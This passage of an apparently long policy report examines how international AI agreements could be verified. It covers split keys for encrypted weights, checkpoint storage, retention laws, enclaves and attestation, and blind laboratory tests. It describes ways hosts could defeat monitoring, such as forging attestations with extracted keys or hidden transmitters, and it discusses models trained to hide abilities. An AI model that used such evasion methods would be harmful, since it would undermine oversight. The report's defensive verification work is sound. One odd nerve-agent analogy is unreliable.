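| Rule | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the key is lost |
|---|---|---|
| One party holds the whole key | 5% | 5% |
| Any two of three shares | 0.7% | 0.7% |
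| All three shares | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring all three shares protects best against theft, but it gives the inspected party a veto. If any two shares are enough, the Verifier and the neutral state can open the file over the inspected party's objection, so the inspected party has to trust the neutral state not to help its rival. The table also understates the danger from a rival that already holds a share. A Verifier that wanted to steal the model would need only one more share, and would have a 10% chance of getting it on the same assumptions. The parties could reduce this risk by giving shares to five holders and requiring three to open the file, with each rival holding at most one.

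*Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026) proposes a similar design for a model that matches buyers with sellers. The weights stay encrypted, and a committee shares the decryption keys. If somebody challenges a result, the committee decrypts the weights, repeats the computation and jointly signs a statement on whether the result fits the model. This keeps the model confidential but requires people to trust the committee. The paper's simpler alternative is to publish the weights so that anyone can check, but doing this with a dangerous model would give everyone access to it.

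Whoever controls the computer on which the shareholders assemble the key can copy both the key and the weights. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for checking the answers of AI services, therefore allows decryption only inside enclaves and only for as long as a re-run takes. It also replaces its keys on a schedule and after security incidents, and refuses requests that use a retired key. Replacing keys helps less with weights than with most secrets. A thief who copied the encrypted file and enough of the shares before the key was replaced can still decrypt that copy, because the system can refuse only requests made through it.

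Encrypting each piece of evidence under its own key limits how much any one disclosure exposes. *TRUST* (2026) describes audits in which every step of an AI system's reasoning has its own key, and each auditor receives only the keys for the steps under review and those immediately before them. An evidence store could similarly encrypt every checkpoint under its own key, so that a dispute about one training segment would require decrypting only two checkpoints out of hundreds.

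Even those two need not be complete. The checking procedure in *Trusting What You Cannot See* loads only a group of neighbouring layers into the enclave, along with the recorded values that passed into and out of that group. Checking ten layers of a model with 100 equally sized layers would expose a tenth of the weights. The developer would also have to store the recorded values, and repeated checks of different layers would gradually expose the whole model unless the enclave erased each piece.

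Some tests can be run without leaving a duplicate behind. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer uploads an encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor uploads encrypted test code and questions. The enclave publishes the result with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test. The auditor never holds the weights, and can trust the score as far as it trusts the chip running the enclave. The signed statement is enough to document a routine test. But if someone later disputes whether the test was any good, a better one can be run only if the developer still has the model.

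### How much storage the duplicates need

A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes (TB) if each weight is a 16-bit number, which is two bytes. That is enough to run the model but not to resume its training. Under common settings (a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, with a widely used optimiser called Adam), a full checkpoint contains four numbers for every weight:

2 bytes (working copy) + 4 bytes (precise copy) + 4 bytes + 4 bytes (two running averages) = 14 bytes

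One checkpoint is therefore 14 TB, and 500 of them are 7,000 TB, or 7 petabytes (PB). The working copy is only a rounded version of the precise one, so it could be left out to save 1 PB. Cankaya and colleagues put the price of a 28 TB hard drive at about €500 in early 2026. At that price, the 250 drives needed for 7 PB cost €125,000. Keeping three copies in separate buildings would cost €375,000 before electricity and staff, which is little compared with the cost of training a model of that size.

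If a run saved checkpoints more often, for a total of 100,000, a single copy of them would need 1,400 PB of storage and €25 million worth of drives. The 100,000 hashes would fit into 3.2 megabytes.

If training is exactly repeatable, the developer can delete most checkpoints and keep only their hashes. Suppose it keeps every tenth checkpoint out of 500 and the Verifier asks for number 237. The developer loads number 230, repeats the seven training segments between the two (1.4% of the run) and produces a file whose hash should match the one it deposited for number 237. Keeping every tenth checkpoint cuts storage from 7 PB to 0.7 PB. Recreating a deleted checkpoint this way is similar to reconstructing a nerve agent from its breakdown products. Developers without exactly repeatable training would have to keep every checkpoint the Verifier might ask for.

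Records of a model's use can take up even more space. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that sends each token to users in a separate message, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the Prover would have to store 1,260 PB a year and the Verifier 200 PB of hashes. The hashes take up this much space because each is 32 bytes long, while the message it represents is only about 200 bytes. The Prover's drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

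Cankaya and colleagues call these figures a pessimistic upper bound. Putting several tokens in each message and hashing many messages together could reduce them by multiple orders of magnitude. But the more traffic a hash covers, the more work each challenge takes, and checking a hash that covered a month of traffic would mean repeating a month of work.

These sizes suggest different rules for different records.

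| Record | What to keep | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The whole file | Only repeating the entire training run could replace it |
| Widely spaced checkpoints | The whole file, including the optimiser's state | Re-runs have to start from them |
| Checkpoints in between | A hash, if training is exactly repeatable | The developer can produce them again |
| Training code, settings and data | Everything | No re-run is possible without them, and 10 trillion tokens need only about 40 TB |
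| Users' questions and the model's answers | Everything until the deadline for challenges, then the hashes and any challenged records | They are bulky and private |
| Audit records | Everything, with both sides | They are small, and a repeated test may come out differently |

A deadline for challenges would greatly reduce the amount of user data the Prover holds. If the Verifier had 30 days to choose which records to challenge, the Prover in the example above would hold about 100 PB at any time instead of 1,260 PB. But the Verifier could no longer go back to older conversations when a new suspicion arose.

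### What current laws make developers keep

Existing laws on AI records mostly cover documents and logs, and the required retention periods vary widely. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the European Union's AI Act will require providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market and automatic logs for at least six months. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to keep model documentation for ten years after release.

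California's *SB 53* (2025) lets developers redact sensitive parts of the safety documents they must publish, but requires them to keep the full text for five years. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence while giving public bodies the power to verify it.

The 2025 version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was stricter than California's law. It required developers to keep enough detail about their safety tests for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The legislature then replaced that text with one modelled on California's, so developers presumably have to keep redacted material for five years in New York too. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The earlier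 version would have been more useful in a dispute over a test score, because California's law doesn't require developers to keep tests repeatable in this way.

In 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and added mandatory independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years. They must keep other redacted information for five years.

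The Illinois law also lets the developer forbid auditors from copying, keeping or removing materials and restrict their note-taking. This protects the weights and trade secrets, but it can leave the auditor with nothing to consult if the developer later disputes the findings. Letting auditors leave with a list of hashes would help. The list would reveal nothing about the materials but would let auditors show later which files they had examined.

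None of these laws requires a developer to keep weights or checkpoints for a foreign inspector, so an AI agreement would have to create that duty.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A lawsuit against OpenAI showed how quickly a duty to preserve evidence can affect people outside the dispute. The New York Times and other publishers had sued for copyright infringement, and they argued that users' deleted conversations might contain evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days.

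OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. It said it kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. The order did not affect Enterprise customers or companies whose contracts ruled out keeping data. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October the parties agreed to end the duty to keep new chats, and OpenAI was free to resume normal deletion of new chats from 26 September. It still had to keep the data it had already saved, along with new data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

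Judge Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected to this too, but Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers therefore received a sample, although the preservation order had covered nearly every consumer conversation for more than four months.

An AI agreement could let the Verifier pick its sample of records by hash soon after the event, so that the Prover would have to keep only those and could delete the rest. The sampled conversations would go to a verification facility rather than to the opposing side. Some users would still object, because they expect a deleted chat to disappear, but far fewer would be affected. This rule suits routine monitoring better than a lawsuit, where nobody knows at the outset what to look for.

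### What follows if the file is missing

An inspected party may say it has lost a file it promised to keep. The Verifier must then decide whether to treat the loss as an accident or as evidence of a violation. Lawyers call the harsher response an adverse inference, where a court assumes the missing evidence would have counted against the party that lost it.

American federal courts sparingly apply the presumption that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when data are lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and they cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to make up for the harm. The judge may presume that the data were unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of them.

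International courts have been cautious too. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships. The International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence because Albania had exclusive control of its territory, but it still required proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. When Britain refused to hand over its naval orders, the court did not hold the refusal against it.

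Proof of intent may be too much to ask under an AI agreement, since the Verifier can't search a government's emails. Whether it is fair to infer a violation without such proof depends largely on how often honest parties lose files. Suppose 50 of 1,000 challenges go to parties that broke the rules, and half of those 50 destroy the file. If 10% of honest parties lose theirs by accident, there will be 95 innocent losses and 25 guilty ones, so only 21% of missing files will come from violators. That share rises to 72% if 1% of honest parties lose their files, and to above 99% if one in 10,000 does.

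An agreement can therefore make the inference fairer by making accidents rare. Three copies in separate buildings are affordable at the prices above, so a party that did not keep them would have a weak excuse. The Verifier can also check during quiet periods that the files still exist. The developer would divide each file into small blocks and build a Merkle tree from their hashes. The Verifier would ask for a few random blocks and check them against the root. As with training segments, if 1% of the file were missing, checking 300 blocks would reveal it 95% of the time. With one-kilobyte blocks, the developer would disclose only 300 kilobytes of a 2 TB model.

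These checks also make the timing of a loss informative. A developer that reports a failed disk in March, before anyone has accused it, deserves more patience than one whose disks all fail the week after a challenge. The Verifier could first ask the developer to regenerate the missing checkpoint and let independent engineers examine the broken disks. Shavit similarly suggests an investigation when an owner claims that many chips have been lost or destroyed. If the developer cannot restore the file or explain the loss, the Verifier could count that part of the training run as unverified and add its computing to the developer's total as if it had all gone into a prohibited run. This would penalize a dishonest developer without anyone having to prove its motive.

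An inspected party is most tempted to destroy a file after an accusation. A workable compromise might be to leave all files with that party in normal times, but require it to deposit an encrypted duplicate, with a split key, within a few days of a formal challenge. The deposit would cover only the disputed model and end with the dispute, although it would be difficult to confirm that the holder had deleted its copy. A developer could still destroy the file in those few days, but it would know that the Verifier had recently confirmed that the file was there.

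## Can the analysis be done on the inspected state's territory?

The OPCW analyses samples on site where possible, partly to protect the plant's secrets. The case for on-site analysis is stronger for model weights, because anyone who obtains the file has the whole model. If the file stays in a guarded building in the developer's own country, the developer doesn't have to trust a courier or a foreign archive.

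The drawback is that the inspected party, as host, controls the building, the electricity and perhaps the computers. Chemical inspectors reduce this problem by bringing their own instrument, but the AI equivalent is much larger. A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up 14 terabytes, and an Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. Just holding the checkpoint for a training re-run therefore takes about 100 chips, or 13 servers with eight chips each, which draw more than 100 kilowatts at full load. Testing the finished model, which takes up 2 terabytes, requires at least 15 chips, or two servers. An inspectorate could ship two servers abroad fairly easily, but for a re-run it might need the host's machines and would certainly need the host's power.

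### Two fears about the same machine

The Verifier fears that the host has altered the equipment to falsify the result. An altered server could test a harmless model instead of the disputed one, or report that a re-run matched when it did not. The host fears that the Verifier's equipment will copy the weights, using hidden storage, a concealed transmitter or test results that secretly encode parts of the file.

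A measure that reassures one side can alarm the other. For example, the Verifier would like to take its server home after the analysis and check it for tampering, but the host can't let a machine leave once it has held the weights.

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same conflict. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment for checking plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing the weapons' design. In this field, authentication means the Verifier's assurance that an instrument's readings are genuine, and certification means the host's assurance that the instrument reveals no secrets. The three parties developed an "information barrier", which enclosed the detector and its computer so that inspectors saw only a red or green light. They never put it into routine use, but proposals for AI verification facilities follow the same principle.

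### From deposited hash to one-word result

Shavit describes such a facility, which he calls a trusted cluster, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. If the Verifier wants to check the training segment between checkpoints 230 and 231, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The Verifier gives the facility the hashes that the developer deposited earlier for the two checkpoints, the training data and the settings.
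2. The developer brings the files. The facility hashes them and compares the results with the deposited values, so a substituted file fails at this point.
3. The facility runs the agreed checking program, which re-runs the segment and compares the result with checkpoint 231. If a chip recorded a snapshot during this segment, the program compares the re-run with that too.
4. The facility can then check the agreement's other rules, for example by examining a random sample of the data or scoring the finished model on agreed tests.
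5. The facility releases the word "passed" or "failed". A failure starts an investigation.

The Verifier has to choose which segments to check without seeing the files. Shavit suggests that the developer might disclose basic facts to guide this choice, such as how far the weights moved between checkpoints. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm those distances, although such proofs are too slow to verify the training itself.

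A one-word result protects the developer's secrets but is a poor basis for an accusation. A government that receives "failed" will want to know which segment failed and by how much, as will other governments before they take sides. The parties therefore need to agree in advance what further details the facility may release after a failure. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues let negotiators decide whether automated checks are enough or whether people should step in when the results are ambiguous.

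### Who would run the facility, and with whose chips?

Proposals for such a facility agree on its purpose but differ on who should control it. Shavit proposes that a trusted third party run it or, if the two sides trust no third party, that they oversee it jointly. Baker and colleagues want small clusters that both sides can physically secure, which could be on the host's territory. Harack and colleagues propose a "neutral" data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. Because they define neutrality by joint control, the site need not be in a neutral country. They warn, however, that its location will affect whether states accept an agreement and what those states expect to happen if one of them withdraws.

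Scher and Thiergart define a mutually trusted data centre as one that every party is confident will not leak. They call this "a tall order" and recommend starting work on it early. They also expect that physical access for inspectors can often substitute for missing technology.

The choice of chips is harder. Shavit suggests avoiding compatibility problems by having one cluster for each type of training chip, which means the facility would buy from the same manufacturers as the developer. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with relying on features inside AI chips. Trust in suppliers is already an issue between the United States and China. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any.

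Published designs would help somewhat. Shavit recommends open-source designs for the part of a chip that protects its keys, and reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to adopt one called Caliptra. But the Verifier would still need to confirm that the factory followed the published design. Comparing a scan of the finished hardware with its design is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

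Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about the most advanced chips, which have tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. They know of no way to image one completely without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. They see more promise in simple monitoring devices made on older production lines. Both sides could supervise the production or inspect the devices afterwards.

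### What an attestation proves

Enclaves would let the Verifier rely on the chip's hardware instead of on the people who run the building. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, explain how attestation works for a public program f, a public input x and a secret input s. The program produces a result r = f(x, s). Two hashes then tie the result to the program:

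m = H(f)

d = H(x ∘ r)

The hardware calculates m, called the measurement, when it loads the program. The program calculates d from its input and result. The hardware then signs m and d together with a private key that the machine's owner should be unable to reach. In a treaty inspection, x would include the deposited hashes and a fresh random number from the Verifier, s would be the weights, and r would be "passed" or "failed".

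The Verifier uses the manufacturer's public certificates to confirm that a genuine enclave produced the signature. It then hashes its own copy of the agreed program and compares the hash with m. Finally, it hashes the input and result it received and compares that hash with d.

Jin and colleagues tested this on Amazon's cloud with a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's answers for unsafe or false content. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, one byte of the signed statement in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. The checks detected every change. Running in the enclave made the work 25% to 38% slower, and checking an attestation took about five milliseconds.

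However, an attestation's measurement covers the program but not the secret input that the host loads afterwards. The agreed program therefore has to hash the weights itself and stop if the hash doesn't match the deposited value. Otherwise, the host could obtain a genuine attestation for the wrong model.

An attestation also doesn't show that the program works well. One guardrail in Jin and colleagues' tests caught only 54% of unsafe content, and an attestation would have been just as valid when it missed the rest. They warn against treating proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. An inspectorate should be equally careful with an attested test score.

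An enclave doesn't limit what its own software writes to a disk or sends over a network, either, as Shiina and colleagues point out. The host has to read the program to find out what it sends. Enclaves also can't guarantee that the analysis will finish, since the host can switch off the power.

### Why a government might defeat it

The whole method depends on keeping the signing key secret. A host that extracted the key from one chip could sign a false "passed" on an ordinary computer, outside any enclave, and the Verifier's three checks would all succeed. A government has years to work on the chips in its possession and can accept ruining many of them.

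Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states. MIRI, where both were researchers, repeated the warning in its 2026 *Summary* of their work and added that current chip security is not designed to stop such states from extracting the key. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia does not intend the confidential computing on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. These opinions are not fully independent, because Scher also contributed to Harack and colleagues' report.

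More direct evidence came in October 2025, when a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the traffic and recovered signing keys from Intel's enclaves. They could then forge evidence that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode. The attack requires physical access, which a host would have.

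The parties could make such attacks harder by monitoring the hardware. Harack and colleagues describe "liveness pings", in which the Verifier sends each chip a challenge every few seconds that can be answered only with that chip's private key. A host that removed a chip to tamper with it would interrupt the replies. But AI chips often break down, so missed replies alone are weak evidence of tampering, and the pings don't help if the host copied the key beforehand. Inspectors would therefore have to be present at installation and might also need to monitor the supply chain.

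Another option is a secure enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody opens it. Scher and Thiergart expect that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

For now, an enclave adds useful protection when both sides guard the room it is in, but one that the host alone controls is too weak a basis for a finding against a government.

### One set to use and another to take apart

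Random selection lets each side examine equipment without removing any machine that has held the weights. The Verifier supplies two identical servers. The host picks one at random for the analysis and takes the other apart. If the Verifier has hidden a transmitter in one server, the host has a 50% chance of finding it. If the Verifier has doctored both, the host will find a transmitter, provided it can recognise one. If the Verifier supplies ten servers and the host dismantles nine, a single doctored server has a 10% chance of being the one in use. If the host supplies the equipment, the Verifier makes the random choice and dismantles the rest.

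Random inspection works well for simple devices but less well for a cluster. Suppose the facility needs 100 chips, and the host supplies 200 so that the Verifier can choose half of them at random to take apart. If the host's attack required 20 altered chips, the chance that all 20 ended up in the working half would be less than one in a million. If it required only one, that chip would escape inspection half the time. Harack and colleagues likewise conclude that random inspection can constrain attacks that need many altered parts but cannot rule out an attack that needs only one.

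These odds also hold only if dismantling a chip reveals the alteration. Harack and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for a whole advanced chip, even with methods that strip it layer by layer. Random selection is therefore more useful for the cables, memory, network devices and enclosures around the chips. The TEE.fail attack used a device added to this kind of hardware.

### Watching untrusted machines from outside

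The parties could also assume that the chips are compromised, and secure everything around them. Inside a verification facility, the network taps that Baker and colleagues propose could confirm that the data passing between the chips matches what the agreed program should produce. Power meters could show whether the chips are doing much more work than the program needs.

A simple device on the only outgoing cable could block everything except "passed" or "failed". Because it would handle so little data, engineers could build it from older components that both sides can examine, as with the traffic-hashing gateway for whole data centres. Harack and colleagues think these external devices might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about how soon they could stop a determined state.

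The device would protect the weights only if nothing else in the room could transmit. Harack and colleagues warn that this is becoming harder to confirm because transmitters keep shrinking and a small drone could carry one into a building. A single shielded room is still easier to search than a commercial data centre.

A compromised chip can give the wrong answer even in a sealed room. Exactly repeatable training could help. Rhyner and colleagues obtained identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips in short runs, and if the method extended to Chinese chips, each side could supply its own machines. The facility would run the same training segment on both sets and compare the hashes. Someone could produce a false match only by corrupting both chip designs in the same way. Neither set of machines could leave afterwards, because both would have held the weights.

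### An auditor that can say only four things

Some checks need judgement that no simple program can provide, such as whether the training code does what its documentation claims. Rowstron designed the AI auditor in *Agentic Witnessing* for such questions. The auditor reads the private files, but a fixed filter blocks any reply to the Verifier except "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The auditor also writes a full explanation and encrypts it so that only the Prover can open it. Both sides keep an encrypted copy, and the Prover can reveal the contents later to defend itself.

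The restriction puts a limit on how much information can leak. Choosing one of four answers conveys at most two bits, so a session of k questions reveals no more than

k × log₂ 4 = 2k bits

A typical allowance of 40 questions per session limits the information the Verifier can extract to 80 bits, so extracting a 2-terabyte model would take 200 billion sessions. Shorter secrets are less safe if the Verifier can return repeatedly. Four sessions would be enough to extract a 256-bit encryption key if the Verifier could ask about it directly and use all four possible answers to each question to convey information. An agreement would therefore need to limit the total number of questions as well as the number per session. The time an answer takes can also convey information, so Rowstron suggests a fixed delay of, say, 20 minutes, but he did not implement it.

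In Rowstron's test on the code behind 21 papers, the auditor had to establish whether each codebase implemented its paper and whether it contained good evidence for the paper's results.

| Question | Answers with the correct paper | Answers with a wrong paper, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no |
| Is there good evidence that the results came from this code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |

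Rowstron checked the five unexpected answers, and they seemed correct to him. In one case, a second AI tool found that the source files were empty shells. The system had also found that Rowstron's own code at first lacked the limit on questions that his draft paper described.

The auditor was much less consistent on three broader questions: whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was good enough for everyday use, and whether it handled encryption correctly. The answers should not have depended on which paper the Verifier had, but 18 of 63 changed between the two experiments. Rowstron describes most of these as borderline. In another case, the auditor reported insecure home-made encryption that the second tool could not find. An inspectorate could use such an auditor to decide where to look more closely, but should not base an accusation on a single answer.

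The experiment tested the auditor's judgement but not whether it could keep the files secret. Rowstron's processor lacked the necessary security features, so he simulated the enclave and its attestation. The auditor also relied on a Gemini model on Google's servers, which received parts of the files. No government would accept this for secret material. A smaller model could run entirely inside the enclave, but it would probably make more mistakes. The second tool also used a Gemini model, so its agreement with the auditor is weaker evidence than an independent check would provide.

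### Can the finding be separated from the secret?

Even with a limit on the number of bits, one truthful answer to "Does this developer use method X?" could save a rival months of research, so the agreement must also restrict what the questions can be about. Rowstron suggests letting the Prover approve each question in advance, although a Prover with something to hide could use this power to block the important ones.

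An article in the American security publication War on the Rocks (2026) treats this problem as the central test of any AI monitoring system. It calls the necessary property "filterability", which means that evidence of compliance must be separable from the secrets around it, by technical means as well as by rules. The inspected party must also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they should not have seen would not be enough.

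The article draws on arms control research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. Inspectors can count silos from a distance, but a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain unrelated trade secrets. AI data centres fall in between because they are large and visible, but the same chips may be used for a commercial product one day and an intelligence task the next.

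Even narrow results can reveal a lot when they accumulate. A series of routine compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of faulty chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, and could store them until it had better AI to analyse them. The author argues that better analysis therefore helps the Verifier detect violations but also increases what the results reveal about the inspected state.

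The author concludes that whether monitoring can achieve filterability against a state "remains conjecture". A verification facility has a better chance than continuous monitoring because it examines a few chosen files and can release a one-word result for each. But the choice of files and the date of the test also reveal information. The parties could hide some of this by testing on a fixed schedule and including files that are not in dispute.

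How much exposure to accept is ultimately a political decision. According to the article, in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that would have required inspections.

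### The searches that OpenAI erased

The Verifier also has secrets and work to protect, and the host can accidentally destroy work stored on its machines. This happened in the New York Times copyright case, six months before the order to preserve ChatGPT logs. OpenAI had given the publishers two virtual machines (simulated computers running on larger servers) on which their lawyers and experts could search its training data. The publishers' lawyers told the court in a letter on 20 November 2024 that OpenAI engineers had erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one machine on 14 November.

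The lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours on the searches since the start of the month. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure or the original file names. According to the letter, this meant the publishers could not use the recovered material to show where their articles had gone into OpenAI's models, and they had to repeat a week's work. They said they had no reason to believe the erasure was intentional.

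OpenAI disputed this account in its own letter. It said the publishers had asked for a change to the machine's configuration, and that the change had removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant only for temporary storage. It saw no reason to think any files were lost.

The two accounts largely agree that file names and folders disappeared, but they differ on who was to blame. A log of every change to the machine, signed by both sides, could have settled much of that argument, but it would not have restored the results. Inspectors working on a host's machines would need a second copy of their notes on a separate drive, in a safe that neither side can open alone. The notes could not leave the site because they would contain extracts from the developer's files, but the inspectors could take a hash of them home each evening. Only the inspectors should be able to alter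 or reset the machine during the inspection.

### A site in a third country

Moving the analysis to a third country would end the host's control over the building and the power supply, but the weights would have to cross a border.

| Risk | Site on the host's territory | Site in a third country |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Lower, because no copy leaves the country | Higher, because the file travels and another government guards the building |
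| Tampering with the machines | The host has the best opportunity | Neither side has an automatic advantage, but either could bribe or hack the operator |
| Interruption of the analysis | The host can cut the power or expel the inspectors | The third country can do so, perhaps under pressure |
| Withdrawal from the agreement | The host could seize the equipment but keeps its file | The developer may be unable to retrieve its file |

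Encryption protects the weights in transit, but the facility must decrypt them to run the model, and the host then depends on the third country's security. A small neutral country would struggle to reach RAND's highest security level on its own.

Hardware can travel more safely than weights. Shavit suggests inspecting randomly chosen chips at a neutral site, after removing any parts that store sensitive data. Some developers might prefer this to admitting foreign inspectors to their data centres. The parties could therefore examine chips and monitoring equipment in a third country and do routine work on the weights in a jointly guarded room in the inspected state.

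A third-country site would be more useful after a formal challenge, when the Verifier no longer trusts the host to keep the power on. If a neutral state already held the encrypted duplicate, it could host the analysis without anyone sending another copy abroad.

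## Can independent laboratories examine a model blind?

Even if the site and the machines are guarded, the result may be unfair, because people choose the tests and interpret the answers. They may do this differently if they know the model belongs to a rival state. Blind analysis protects against this, and with an AI model it can hide three things.

| What stays hidden | From whom | Fault it removes | Fault that can remain |
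|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's identity | The laboratory | Bias for or against the accused | Honest mistakes |
| The weights | The evaluator | Theft of the model by the people testing it | Bias, if the evaluator knows whose model it is |
| The test questions | The developer | Training the model to pass those questions | A badly designed test |

The IAEA's code numbers hide only the identity of the inspected state. Hiding the test has little use in chemistry, since knowing the test in advance does not change a solvent's composition. But a developer can train a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models.

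### How a laboratory qualifies to analyse chemical samples

According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, any laboratory in a member state can seek designation, which puts it on the organisation's certified list. It must be accredited to a recognised quality standard and pass regular proficiency tests, which cover chain of custody and reporting as well as chemistry.

According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), to qualify, a laboratory must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests, and its three latest grades must be three A's, or two A's and a B. An A means that the laboratory identified every planted chemical with enough supporting data, and a B means that it did so for all but one. In March 2026 the list had 29 laboratories in 24 countries. Four of the laboratories were suspended and could not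 receive real samples.

*Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024) describes the test, which imitates a real case, from the viewpoint of a laboratory head in Türkiye. Each laboratory receives two sets of material, such as soil and an organic liquid. Each set has a sample with planted chemicals, a blank of similar material without them, and a control with other known chemicals. The laboratory has 15 days to analyse everything and report. One or two of the planted chemicals are often missing from the reference databases. A laboratory that reports a chemical that is not there fails the test.

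In the round that ended in March 2026, the OPCW (2026) planted seven chemicals. Of the 25 regular participants, 12 got an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D. Hungary's laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because it had not supplied enough data to support any of the identifications. Laboratories that make errors must explain the cause and the remedy before they can take part again.

Laboratories in rival states take the same test, and in that round both of China's designated laboratories, both of Russia's, Iran's only one and one of the two in the United States got A's. The Director-General can therefore find competent laboratories outside the countries in a dispute. The OPCW does not publicly disclose which laboratories it uses, which also makes it harder to put pressure on them. Forman and Gregg (2014) report in *Chemical Analysis in Verification* that after the 2013 sarin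 attack in Ghouta, the environmental samples went to two designated laboratories and the blood and tissue samples to two others. All four sent preliminary reports within eight days.

### A suspect model and two controls

No AI agreement has a test like this, but most of the design would carry over. Suppose an agreement bans models that developers have trained to hide a hacking ability. The inspectorate gives several laboratories access to three models, labelled K, L and M, at a verification facility. One is the suspect model, one is a clean control that hides nothing, and one is a violating control with a deliberately hidden ability. Only the inspectorate knows which is which. The violating control's hidden ability could be harmless, such as solving chess problems.

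If a laboratory misses the violation in the violating control, it may have missed the same thing in the suspect model, so its finding that the suspect is clean is weak evidence. A finding that the suspect is in violation is also weak evidence if the laboratory reports a violation in the clean control.

| Result on the controls | Verdict on the suspect | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| All laboratories correct | All say "violating" | Strong evidence of a violation, if the laboratories used different methods |
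| All laboratories correct | All say "clean" | Probably no violation of the kind in the control, but perhaps one of another kind |
| All laboratories correct | They disagree | One method may have found something that the others cannot detect, so another laboratory should examine the evidence |
| One laboratory wrong | Any | Its verdict should not count until it has explained the error |
| All miss the violating control | All say "clean" | The tests cannot detect this kind of violation, and the result is "unknown" |

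Some hypothetical figures show how much agreement between laboratories strengthens the evidence. Suppose each laboratory detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of clean models, and other evidence suggests a 10% chance that the suspect model violates the rules. The odds of a violation therefore start at 1 to 9. Each "violating" verdict multiplies these odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8, and each "clean" verdict multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22.

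| Verdicts on the suspect | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| One laboratory says "violating" | 47% |
| Two say "violating" | 88% |
| One says "violating" and one says "clean" | 16% |
| Two say "clean" | 0.5% |

A single accusation would be wrong more often than right here, even though the laboratory is fairly good. The second row assumes that the two laboratories make their mistakes independently, which is hard to achieve with AI models.

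One pair of controls cannot measure a laboratory's error rates. A laboratory that guessed would get both right a quarter of the time. A laboratory with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would still have a 4% chance of judging 30 clean models in a row correctly (0.9³⁰). An inspectorate would need to see about 30 clean models, all judged correctly, to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 10%, and about 300 for 1%. Laboratories would have to build this record through regular proficiency tests, long before a dispute.

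New tests also take years to develop. The OPCW began exercises on biological toxins in 2016. It has since held seven exercises and two trial tests, the second of which ended in March 2026, but it still has no official toxin test (OPCW, 2026).

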